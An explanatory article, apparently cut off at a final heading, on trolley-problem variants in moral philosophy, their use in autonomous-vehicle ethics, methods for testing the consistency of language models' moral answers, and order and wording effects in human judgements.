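# Trolley-problem variants as tests of autonomous vehicles and learned moral judgement

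## What is the trolley problem, and how did it reach self-driving cars?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. In its best-known form, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people who hear the story think it is permissible to turn the tram, but most of them also think it is wrong to kill one person in certain other ways that would save the same five. The puzzle is to explain the difference. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the main cases between 1967 and 1985 with human agents in mind. Since about 2014, researchers have applied them to machines, first to ask what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, and later to question AI models that answer in words.

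People now commonly use "trolley case" broadly, for any scenario in which someone can prevent harm to some people only by allowing or causing harm to others. A variant changes one or more details of a case, such as the number of people or where they stand.

### Five against one

The runaway tram first appeared almost in passing in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which compares two stories. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he takes will die. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both stories, one death would save five people. Yet Foot assumed we would say without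 hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most of us would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

A single tragic choice on a track is therefore only part of the trolley problem. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that the academic puzzle starts when two cases end in the same harms but most people judge them differently.

Foot answered by distinguishing a negative duty to refrain from injuring people from a positive duty to bring them aid. The negative duty is generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should cause as little injury as he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to bring aid, so the driver's case does not settle whether the judge may do it.

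Thomson challenged this answer by changing who controls the trolley. In a 1976 paper, quoted at length in the lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, she named the problem and replaced the driver with Frank, a passenger whose driver has just died of shock. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) made the agent a bystander walking past a switch. He kills one person if he throws the switch, but only lets five die if he doesn't. By Foot's reasoning he is in the judge's position and should not throw it, but Thomson thought he was permitted to.

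Thomson also described cases in which killing one person to save five seems wrong. In Transplant, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. In the footbridge case, which dates from 1976, the only way to stop the trolley is to drop a heavy weight in front of it, and the only one available is a very large man leaning over the railing. Everyone Thomson asked said that it was not permissible to push him. Her loop case, which she introduced in 1985, returns to the switch, but the side track curves round and rejoins the main line. The trolley would reach the five from the other side if the body of the one man on the loop did not stop it. Thomson reported that some people felt more uneasy about this case, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

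| Case | If the agent does nothing | Does the rescue need the one person? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Kills five | No | May turn |
| Bystander | Lets five die | No | May turn |
| Loop | Lets five die | Yes | May turn |
| Footbridge | Lets five die | Yes | May not push |
| Transplant | Lets five die | Yes | May not operate |

The numbers are the same in every row. The middle columns correspond to the two distinctions philosophers most often use, and neither column predicts the last one.

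### Doing, allowing and using

To do harm is to bring it about, as when someone holds a man's head under water. To allow harm is to fail to prevent it when one could have, as when someone watches a man drown without throwing him a rope. This distinction differs from the one between moving and keeping still, because a person can do harm by keeping still. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, by Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. Thomson's driver, likewise, would drive the trolley into five men by just sitting there.

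The distinction between killing and letting die still matters in the bystander case. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a version with five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could throw the switch or leave it as he pleased, but clearly he must leave it. So the fact that turning the trolley kills someone counts against turning it, and in the original case something outweighs it.

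The other distinction is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Harm is a means when the plan depends on it, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but could succeed without it. Under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of Catholic moral thought, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means, if the good is large enough to justify it. In Foot's illustration, if the man on the side track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not climb down and kill him with a crowbar, but if the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge has to find another way to kill him. Thomson offered something closer to a test, which is to suppose that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts and ask whether the agent could still save the five. The bystander could, but the surgeon and the agent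 on the footbridge could not.

This sorts most of the cases correctly, but if Thomson's verdict on the loop is right, the loop is a counterexample, because there too the rescue fails without the one man. Foot had the opposite kind of counterexample, in which a death is only a side effect but causing it still seems wrong. Doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move.

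People also may not apply the distinction between intended and foreseen harm neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes someone who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many would say that this person intended the workman's death, although the workman is no more a means here than when the trolley is diverted to save five people. Joshua Knobe's experiments support this concern, since they found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. People may therefore sometimes call a harm intended because they already think the act was wrong, even though the intention is supposed to explain why it was wrong.

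Thomson's 1985 proposal set two conditions. The agent must save the five by redirecting an existing threat from them to the one, and the steps taken to do so must not themselves infringe the one person's rights. Turning the trolley meets both conditions. Pushing a man off a bridge fails the second, because shoving him infringes his rights whether or not a trolley is coming. She tested the first condition with two hospital cases. If lethal fumes are drifting towards a room of five, someone may deflect them towards a room of one. If a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the machine that would hold it up would release lethal fumes into the room of the one, nobody may switch it on. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting threats, and nothing else, should be specially permitted.

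In 2008 Thomson withdrew her verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, and that someone unwilling to make that sacrifice may not impose it on a stranger. One critic, FitzPatrick, replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons for limiting the damage remain. Philosophers already disagreed about the rule behind the verdicts, and since Thomson's reversal they have also disagreed about one of the central verdicts. Anyone who tests a machine on these cases therefore has no agreed set of correct answers, but can use pairs of cases whose differences philosophers have already analysed.

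### From the tracks to the road

Just before introducing the tram driver, Foot's paper describes a pilot choosing which area to hit with a crashing aeroplane. Lillehammer remarks in a footnote that the pilot would presumably die too. The pilot's death made little difference to Foot's argument, but the danger to the occupant became central when the problem was applied to cars.

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, set out his tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill you. One life is at stake either way, so counting lives doesn't help decide what the car should do.

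Millar mainly asked who should decide. He argued that for the person in the car this is in effect an end-of-life decision. In medicine, doctors generally leave such decisions to the patient, and we call it paternalism when they impose their own. Designers who fix the answer for every customer would be paternalistic in the same way, he argued, so in serious cases the car should carry out a preference that its user has expressed beforehand. Millar accepted that asking about every possible crash would be unworkable. Handing over control at the last moment would not solve the problem either, because, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out, there may be no time to react. Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety* describes a poll of the site's readers in which 64% wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child and 36% wanted it to swerve. Almost half called the choice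 easy. A volunteer poll on a robotics website is weak evidence about the public, but it does suggest that people can find a case easy and still disagree about it.

The following year, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) tested the idea in controlled surveys, using three situations. In the first, a car must kill several pedestrians or swerve into one passer-by, which is roughly the tram driver's choice. In the second, it must kill one pedestrian or its own passenger, much as in the tunnel. In the third, it must kill several pedestrians or its passenger. The first and third differ only in who dies if the car swerves. A rule of minimising deaths would make the car swerve in both, but the researchers expected trouble because buyers might accept the rule only when someone else would die.

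Their surveys of Americans supported this. In one, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. But when people imagined themselves and a relative in the car, the median likelihood they gave of buying one that minimised deaths was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

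The version that most people have seen is the brake-failure dilemma. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online survey of choices between crash outcomes, gives an example in which a car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). As in Thomson's story, where the driver stamps on the brakes in vain, the brake failure removes the option of stopping. But the dilemma is much messier than Thomson's cases, because someone who picks a side may be responding to age, the red light, the passengers' claims on their own car or the swerve itself, and a single answer cannot show which.

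The roles have also changed. Thomson's bystander has no special duty to any of the six people, but a car has a passenger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the fair question of whether the car owes that passenger more than it owes a pedestrian, and whether drivers accept a risk that people on the pavement do not. The bystander also makes a single decision on the spot, while whoever programs a car decides in advance for every copy of the software.

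### Two kinds of machine

Engineers call the software of a self-driving car a driving stack because it traditionally consists of layers that feed one another. The perception layer turns readings from cameras, radar and often laser scanners into a list of objects, such as a probable pedestrian 30 metres ahead who is walking left. The prediction layer estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds and how likely each path is. The motion planner then scores the car's own possible paths with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things like collision risk and harsh braking. It picks a path with a low total, a controller turns that path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats. At ten cycles a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h gets a new plan about every 1.4 metres. Some newer systems replace several or all of the layers with one neural network trained on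 recorded driving, but the output is still a path or a control command.

A planner of this kind scores staying in lane as one possible path, just as it scores swerving, so it has no separate option of doing nothing. The distinction between doing and allowing harm, which Foot and Thomson debated for years, makes no difference to the result unless an engineer adds a term for it or the training data happen to contain something similar.

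The other kind of machine, the large language model (LLM), answers moral questions. It is a neural network that its developers train to predict text. A tester gives it a written input, called a prompt, which for a trolley case usually contains the story, a question and an instruction to reply with, for example, A or B. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the software selects one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's choice is a learned moral judgement because it comes from fitting the model to data, not from a rule that someone wrote.

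The answer probability is the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. Suppose that after the prompt it gives 0.60 to "A" and 0.20 to "B", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other openings, such as the first word of a refusal. Testers often compare the two permitted answers alone:

P(A, given A or B) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

If the software draws answers at random according to these probabilities, about three in four of the usable replies will be A. If it always takes the most likely token, every reply will be A, and a model split 51 to 49 will look the same as one split 99 to 1. Testers cannot see these probabilities in many commercial models, and many of those models write out long reasoning before they answer, so testers commonly ask the same question many times and count the answers. Whether it is read directly or estimated by counting, 0.75 describes how often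 a certain piece of text follows another rather than the strength of a moral conviction.

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text and answers in text. A tester can show it a drawing of the crossing instead of a written description, but the result is then harder to interpret, because a model that spares the smaller group may have miscounted the people in the picture.

When a language model writes that the car should swerve, it is responding to a scene whose facts the prompt guarantees, including who will die. A planner outputs only positions and speeds, which it computes from estimates that may be wrong. Foot had already observed that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, and a planner always works under that kind of uncertainty. If a car veers towards one pedestrian and away from five, it may have taken the numbers into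 account, or its perception layer may have failed to detect the one. Some experimental driving systems now include a language model that describes the road or explains the car's behaviour, but a tester still has to record the explanation and the path separately because nothing guarantees that they match.

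## When does a changed answer count as an inconsistency?

If a system diverts the trolley in one variant but not in the next, it may be responding to a real moral difference, or it may follow no stable rule. The tester can't tell which from the two answers alone. Telling them apart depends on whether the change between the variants ought to matter, and the tester has to decide that before running the test.

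An invariance test changes something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and checks that the answer stays the same. A sensitivity test changes a feature the tester thinks matters, such as the number of people at risk, and checks that the answer responds as it should. Both tests are easiest to interpret with a minimal pair, two cases that differ in only one feature, because then only that feature or chance can explain a changed answer.

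Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, base their measure on the distinction between morally relevant and irrelevant features. They call a system's policy coherent if its verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant features change, and respond when relevant features change. This lets them test a system without first agreeing on the right answer to any dilemma, although somebody still has to decide which features are relevant.

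### Five conditions

Let p be the probability that a system turns the trolley in a given case, and let A ≻ B mean that the system judges act A worse than act B.

| Condition | Formula | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | p(x) = p(x′), if x and x′ state the same facts | It turns the trolley when "five workmen will die" but not when "the trolley will kill five workmen" |
| Option swap | p(turning comes first) = p(turning comes second) | It picks option A whichever act has that label |
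| Group size | If m > n, then p(m people ahead) ≥ p(n people ahead) | It turns the trolley to save three people but not to save four |
| Transitivity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C | It judges the footbridge push worse than the loop and the loop worse than the ordinary switch, but the switch worse than the push |
| Repetition | p² + (1 − p)² = 1 | It turns the trolley on Monday's run and not on Tuesday's |

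The rewording condition applies only if the facts are the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) produced such variants with a prompt to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, the time of day or a minor hobby, and leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. No moral theory gives weight to the weather as such, and although rain would lengthen a real car's braking distance, these stories fix the outcome. The trolley problem's famous name may itself set off a stock reply, so *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares a prompt that opens with "You know the Trolley Problem" with one that tells the whole story.

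Small differences between wordings may also be due to chance. Libert and colleagues therefore take the variance of the rates across wordings and subtract the variance expected from random sampling, p̄(1 − p̄)/n, where p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of runs per wording. Suppose five wordings, with 100 runs each, give turning rates of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The variance is 0.00625, and sampling accounts for 0.0025 of it. The square root of the remaining 0.00375 is about 0.06, so the wording shifts the rate by roughly six percentage points.

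When the options are swapped, a consistent system chooses the same act, so the letter it answers with should change. A system that answers "A" both times has changed its moral choice. Testers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after an alteration that should not matter. They also counterbalance, presenting each option equally often in each position, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does in its test of transitivity.

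The group-size condition is deliberately weak. It requires only that the chance of saving a group doesn't fall as the group grows. Libert and colleagues call this monotonicity and apply it only along a single scale, such as the amount of harm, with everything else fixed. A system may switch its verdict once, at some threshold, but it may not switch back.

The repetition formula gives the probability that two independent runs agree, and it equals 1 only when p is 0 or 1. In the earlier token example, p is 0.75, so the probability of agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, and more than a third of repeated pairs would disagree. Libert and colleagues use a related condition, decisiveness, and count a system that always declines to intervene as decisive.

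### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose two systems face the bystander's switch, with one person on the side track and two, three or five people on the main track. The table gives the probability that each system turns the trolley.

| People ahead | System X, turning listed first | System X, turning listed second | System Y, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
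| 5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

System X passes the group-size test, since its probabilities rise in both columns, but it fails the option-swap test because swapping the options changes its probability by 40 percentage points in every row. System Y passes the option-swap test but fails on group size, because its probability of turning the trolley falls when the group grows from two people to three.

System X's flip rate also depends on how the tester scores its answers. If we record only its likelier answer, reversing the order of the options flips that answer with two or three people ahead but not with five, so a tester who used only the classic five-against-one case would report a flip rate of zero. Averaging the two orders gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 for two, three and five people, which looks like a sensible response to the number of people ahead. Counterbalancing removes position bias from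 the average, but a user who asks once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

Real models can also be consistent under one kind of change and inconsistent under another. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without extended reasoning, gave the same verdict on all ten pairs of reworded cases, but in three of ten other sets its verdict changed when only a person's demographic details did. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training reduced the share of pairs on which a model's verdict flipped under reordering from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the rate at which it sided with whoever told the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

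Calling the demographic result a failure assumes that demographic details should not matter. Many people would accept that for race, but fewer would for age. Philosophers disagree even about features that seem much safer to treat as irrelevant.

### Do the numbers matter?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that the number of people matters in itself, though it looks like the least controversial feature to vary. In his example, someone has a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each.

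Taurek thinks that if the one person, David, owns the drug, he may keep it. If the five object that their deaths would be worse than his, David can ask "worse for whom?", since his own death is worse for him. But if David may put his own life first, Taurek argues, another owner who likes David may do the same on his behalf, so the number of people alone cannot create a duty to save the five. Taurek thinks an owner with no ties to any of the six should flip a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same even for fifty against one. His reason is that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's.

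Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned the step from David to the other owner. He restated the argument with one stranger's life against another stranger's arm, and asked whether we might have a duty to save the life even if the arm's owner had no such duty. A permission to favour oneself may not extend to third parties. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that Taurek's position itself leads to inconsistent choices. It is also unclear how widely the position applies, because Taurek's owner chooses whom to save, while the bystander has to harm someone. Thomson thought it possible, "though by no means certain", that Taurek would flip a coin for the trolley too.

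If Taurek would toss a coin here, a machine built on his view would turn the trolley with probability 0.5 whether two people or fifty were ahead. It would pass the group-size test, because its probability of turning never falls as the group grows, but it would do as badly as possible on repetition, with two runs agreeing only half the time. Libert and colleagues would penalize it for indecision, but Taurek would think it fair. Someone who believes that numbers count can still want some randomness. According to *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a coin toss may be right between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone an equal chance may outweigh one extra life.

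The answer format is part of the problem. If the prompt allowed "flip a coin" as a third answer, Taurek's machine could give it every time and pass the repetition test.

### Do small differences matter?

Thomson's loop case, in which the one man's body stops the trolley, can serve as an invariance test or a sensitivity test, depending on the tester's moral view. A system might turn the trolley at the ordinary switch but refuse to at the loop. By Thomson's 1985 standard, those answers are inconsistent, because the extra track makes no moral difference. Someone who believes that killing a person as a means is much harder to justify than killing him as a side effect would say that the system responded correctly to a morally relevant difference.

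Thomson reversed her view of the bystander case in 2008 by considering a version in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that he has no duty to do so, but that if he is unwilling, he may not turn it onto the workman instead and must let the five die. She then drew the same conclusion for the original case, where he has only two options.

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) objects that a conclusion about a choice between three options need not hold when there are only two. For example, someone who can stop a murderer by shooting him in the leg may not kill him, but may do so if killing is the only way to stop him. Even an option that nobody would take can make a difference, because having to choose between oneself and another person might create a duty to treat the two alike. Kamm thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman whether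 there are two options or three. She argues that we may sometimes impose sacrifices that nobody has to volunteer for, as when a state drafts soldiers, or when someone shields five people from a trolley knowing that it will bounce off towards one.

*Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that her later position is mistaken. Whoever is right, it would be odd to call Thomson inconsistent for changing her answer, since she had found a new argument in between. When a language model answers the same prompt differently in two separate conversations, no new argument explains the change, so it counts as an inconsistency.

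Kamm's method depends on small differences between trolley cases, which she describes as constructed "like scientific experiments" to separate principles that agree about ordinary situations. Foot's account allows a driver who would otherwise kill five people to kill one instead. Kamm tests this by giving the driver a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. She uses a button so that the verdict can't be attributed to a dislike of pushing people, and she concludes that he may not press it. She also concludes that he may not stop the trolley with a bomb if a fragment would kill a bystander. He may turn the trolley, and she thinks he may still do so from a trackside switch if he has fallen off and is no longer driving it into anyone. These verdicts fit a rule about the ways in which an agent may come to kill someone, but they would look inconsistent to a tester who recorded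 only that one person died instead of five each time.

### Can an extra option change the verdict?

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, suspected that many such distinctions come from habits of thought that have nothing to do with morality. In his Switches and Skates case, a trolley is about to kill six people, and the agent has four options:

- do nothing, and let the six die
- switch the trolley to a line where it kills three
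- send a light trolley into it, killing the two passengers
- start a heavy man's roller skates by remote control, so that he rolls in front of the trolley, stops it and dies

Unger reports that most people approve of sending in the skater. When he removes the two middle options, which leaves something close to the footbridge case, most people respond that sending in the skater is terribly wrong. But when people see the two cases side by side, they agree that the conduct is morally the same in both. Unger gives no counts, so this is informal evidence. He also warns that people's answers depend on which case they see first, an effect psychologists have since measured, and says he varied the order for that reason.

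The pattern breaks a condition not among the five above. If an act is the right choice from a set of options, it should still be right without the options that nobody was going to take. Tests with only two options cannot detect this kind of failure.

Unger considers two explanations. One is that the extra options correct a mistake people make when there are only two, which is to see the skater as uninvolved in the six people's problem and treat that as a reason to leave him out of it. The other is that the extra options disorient people, who start minimising losses and forget a sound prohibition on harming the innocent. Unger prefers the first. He points to a version in which the skater loses only a foot, where most people still disapprove with two options and approve with four. He finds it hard to believe that only a fanatic would trade one foot for six lives. He may be right, but that doesn't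 show that the first explanation also holds when the skater dies.

Kamm replies in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss* (1998) that permitting an act in one context and forbidding it in another is not in general inconsistent. Suppose that pushing a man in front of a trolley would only paralyse him. Pushing him may be wrong if the alternative is to do nothing. But if the agent is permitted to redirect the trolley onto the same man, and is about to kill him that way, pushing him instead becomes permissible because it is better for him. Kamm calls this the Principle of Secondary Permissibility. She notes that it does not cover Switches and Skates, where the extra options do not make the skater's fate less bad. The philosopher David Lewis instead accepted Unger's account of what drives people's answers, but denied that those factors are morally irrelevant.

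### How much does the additive fallacy excuse?

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, raised a problem for minimal pairs in general. Philosophers often change one factor, see whether the verdict changes, and draw a conclusion about that factor in all cases. Brown (2020) points out in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that such contrast arguments presuppose additivity, which in ethics is the assumption that each factor makes a separate contribution and the verdict depends on the total.

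Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, writes the assumption as a formula. Each factor x is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a fixed weight w. On one version, an act is permissible if and only if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

If that were right, a weight learned from one well-chosen pair would hold in every other case, but different pairs seem to give different results. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who finds his cousin already drowning and, for the same motive, lets him die. The two seem equally bad, which suggests that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kamm's trolley case with five people on each track suggests that killing is worse, since the bystander must then leave the switch alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if such pairs were all valid proofs, they would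 together prove a contradiction. Kagan avoids the contradiction by arguing that a feature may matter in one case and not in another.

An example that Keeling takes from the philosopher John Horty shows the limits of fixed weights. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose, then, that one should run when it is both hot and rainy or when it is neither, but not when it is only one. For heat alone to rule out the run, w₁ − w₂ must be negative, and for rain alone to do so, −w₁ + w₂ must be negative. These sum to zero, so they can't both be negative, and no fixed weights work. Keeling acknowledges that a defender of additivity can reply that the basic reason is discomfort, not heat or rain.

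A machine is not inconsistent merely because it lets the number of people decide the switch case but gives that number little weight in the footbridge case. This holds only if the cases differ in some other morally relevant way. Swapping A and B or running the prompt again changes nothing that could make the number of people matter more or less.

The excuse can also be checked by rewording the cases, since a real difference in how a system treats the footbridge should persist. If turning or pushing drops from 0.9 at the switch to 0.1 on the footbridge in each of five wordings, the system appears to distinguish the two cases. If the drop appears in two wordings and reverses in the other three, there is no distinction for Kagan's argument to excuse. Libert and colleagues' design allows this kind of check because it combines each of five wordings with each of five levels of stakes.

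Transitivity is harder to assess, because a system can violate it while applying the same rule every time. A system might compare deaths by number unless the ages differ by more than thirty years, in which case it judges the younger person's death worse. It would judge the deaths of three 70-year-olds worse than those of two 45-year-olds, and the deaths of two 45-year-olds worse than that of one 20-year-old. But it would judge the death of the 20-year-old worse than those of the three 70-year-olds. Rewording the questions, swapping the options or repeating the trials would reveal nothing wrong, because each answer would stay the same.

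Most philosophers, but not all, would call this cycle an error. In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Stuart Rachels offers counterexamples to the claim that "better than" is transitive. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Parfit's remark that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it arises merely because extra people exist. If a feature can matter in one comparison but not in another, cycles become possible. The system above still has a practical problem. If there were three tracks with one of these groups on each, it would rank every choice below another.

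### Errors on any view

Whether a flip is a moral error also depends on whether the system is asked to choose an act or to judge whether the act is permissible. In 1985 Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley but is not required to. If she was right, a system that turns the trolley when that option comes first and leaves it when that option comes second does nothing wrong, because both acts are permissible. But if the system is asked whether turning the trolley is permissible, "yes" in one order and "no" in the other cannot both be right.

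If a system changes its answer about whether an act is permissible when the question is reworded, the options are swapped or the question is repeated, that is an error on any moral view, provided the facts stay the same. If the question is what to do, a changed answer is an error only if one option is required. Even Taurek could not defend always picking the first option as a fair lottery, because it gives both groups an equal chance only if someone else has shuffled the options.

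Failing a group-size test is an error on almost any moral view. Someone who maximises lives saved, someone who flips a coin and someone who never turns the trolley would all pass, and it is hard to think of a reason to rescue three people that would disappear when a fourth joined them. Cyclic preferences are errors on any view that accepts transitivity. A verdict that changes with an extra option, a loop of track or a person's age is an error only on some views, and a tester who counts it as one should say which.

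## How consistent are people when trolley cases are varied?

People often make the same error as a model that changes its verdict when a question is reworded. Psychologists have been testing people on variants of the trolley problem since the 1990s. The average ranking of the main cases is much the same across dozens of countries, but one person's answer can depend on which case came before it and may be different a week later. Anyone who trains a model on human answers, or grades it against them, has to account for both findings.

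### Wording and order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, ran the rewording test on people. Some participants read about throwing the switch as saving the five workmen, and others read about it as killing the one on the side track. Everyone knew that five would live and one would die, but people were more willing to throw the switch when the wording was about saving. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas affected answers in a series where all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that such effects are not always large and do not always appear.

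Moral judgements can depend on the adjective used in the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short stories, including a trolley case, using one of four words. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This needn't be an inconsistency, since an act can be wrong without the agent deserving blame, but it makes surveys that use different words hard to compare. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports a more troubling finding, that moral judgements can fully reverse when people give them through a different task, even when the same person does both tasks.

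In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) found that people rated turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case as less permissible when they had first read a case of pushing someone than when they had first read the ordinary switch case. Thomson had used her own verdict on the loop case to argue against the doctrine of double effect, and Liao and colleagues contend that their result undermines that verdict's value as evidence.

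In a comment on Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that philosophers may accept turning the trolley in loop cases because Thomson introduced the loop right after the ordinary switch. When he showed undergraduates the footbridge case first and then a looping case of his own, most of those who gave an opinion thought it impermissible to kill the one person in both. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, but Otsuka also cites an online test that counted only the first case each visitor saw. Visitors who began with a case much like Thomson's loop split evenly.

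Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes people's judgements only of acts they normally accept, and only when the case just before involved an act they reject. Seeing the footbridge case first would therefore make people judge the switch case more harshly, but seeing the switch case first would not make them judge the footbridge case more leniently. Their experiment largely confirmed this rule, though a larger one, on academics, suggests that it is roughly right but too strict.

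### Do philosophers do better?

The order in which trolley cases are presented affects even professional philosophers' judgements, which suggests that order effects aren't due only to unfamiliarity with the cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. According to Schwitzgebel's *A response to critiques* (2015), 73% of philosophers rated a footbridge-type case and the switch case as morally equivalent when the footbridge-type case came first, compared with 54% when the switch case came first.

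The second experiment in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* was designed to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and one other, either pushing a hiker off a footbridge or dropping someone through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

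| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of the switch case changed most with the order of the cases, as Wiegmann and colleagues would predict, but ratings of the other two cases also changed a little. On average, people rated turning the trolley on the good side of the scale if they saw the switch case first, and slightly on the bad side if they had just read about a push or a drop.

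Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equivalently when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among the other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

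The same people also answered a question about a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar one about a nuclear accident. For the disease, they could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain or one with a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% took it when the same options were described by how many would die.

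The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles. In the first experiment, in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether it is worse to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, which is roughly what the doctrine of double effect holds. Among philosophers who had seen the switch first, 62% agreed, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to favour or discourage agreement, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced. But in the second experiment, 59% agreed after the switch and 62% after the push or drop. Only 66 philosophers had taken the test under conditions close to the original, too few to settle whether order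 affects principles.

Critics have asked whether the changed verdicts are errors. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone may learn something from the first case and reasonably apply it to the second, much as Thomson reversed her verdict after thinking about a new case. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn anything from two cases they have known for years. Regina Rini is also puzzled by the result, because a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem dozens of times should remember the answer whatever the order of the cases. She suggests that the philosophers who shifted may never have had a settled view, which would do no harm as long as they don't build theories on their intuitions. The second experiment found no sign that people who called their views stable were less affected by order, but Rini doubts that professionals will readily describe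 their own opinions as unstable.

Across all participants, 24% rated the push and the switch equivalently when the cases were presented in one order, and 45% did in the other. At least a fifth would therefore have answered differently if the order had been reversed, but most may not have been affected.

### The same ranking in 42 countries

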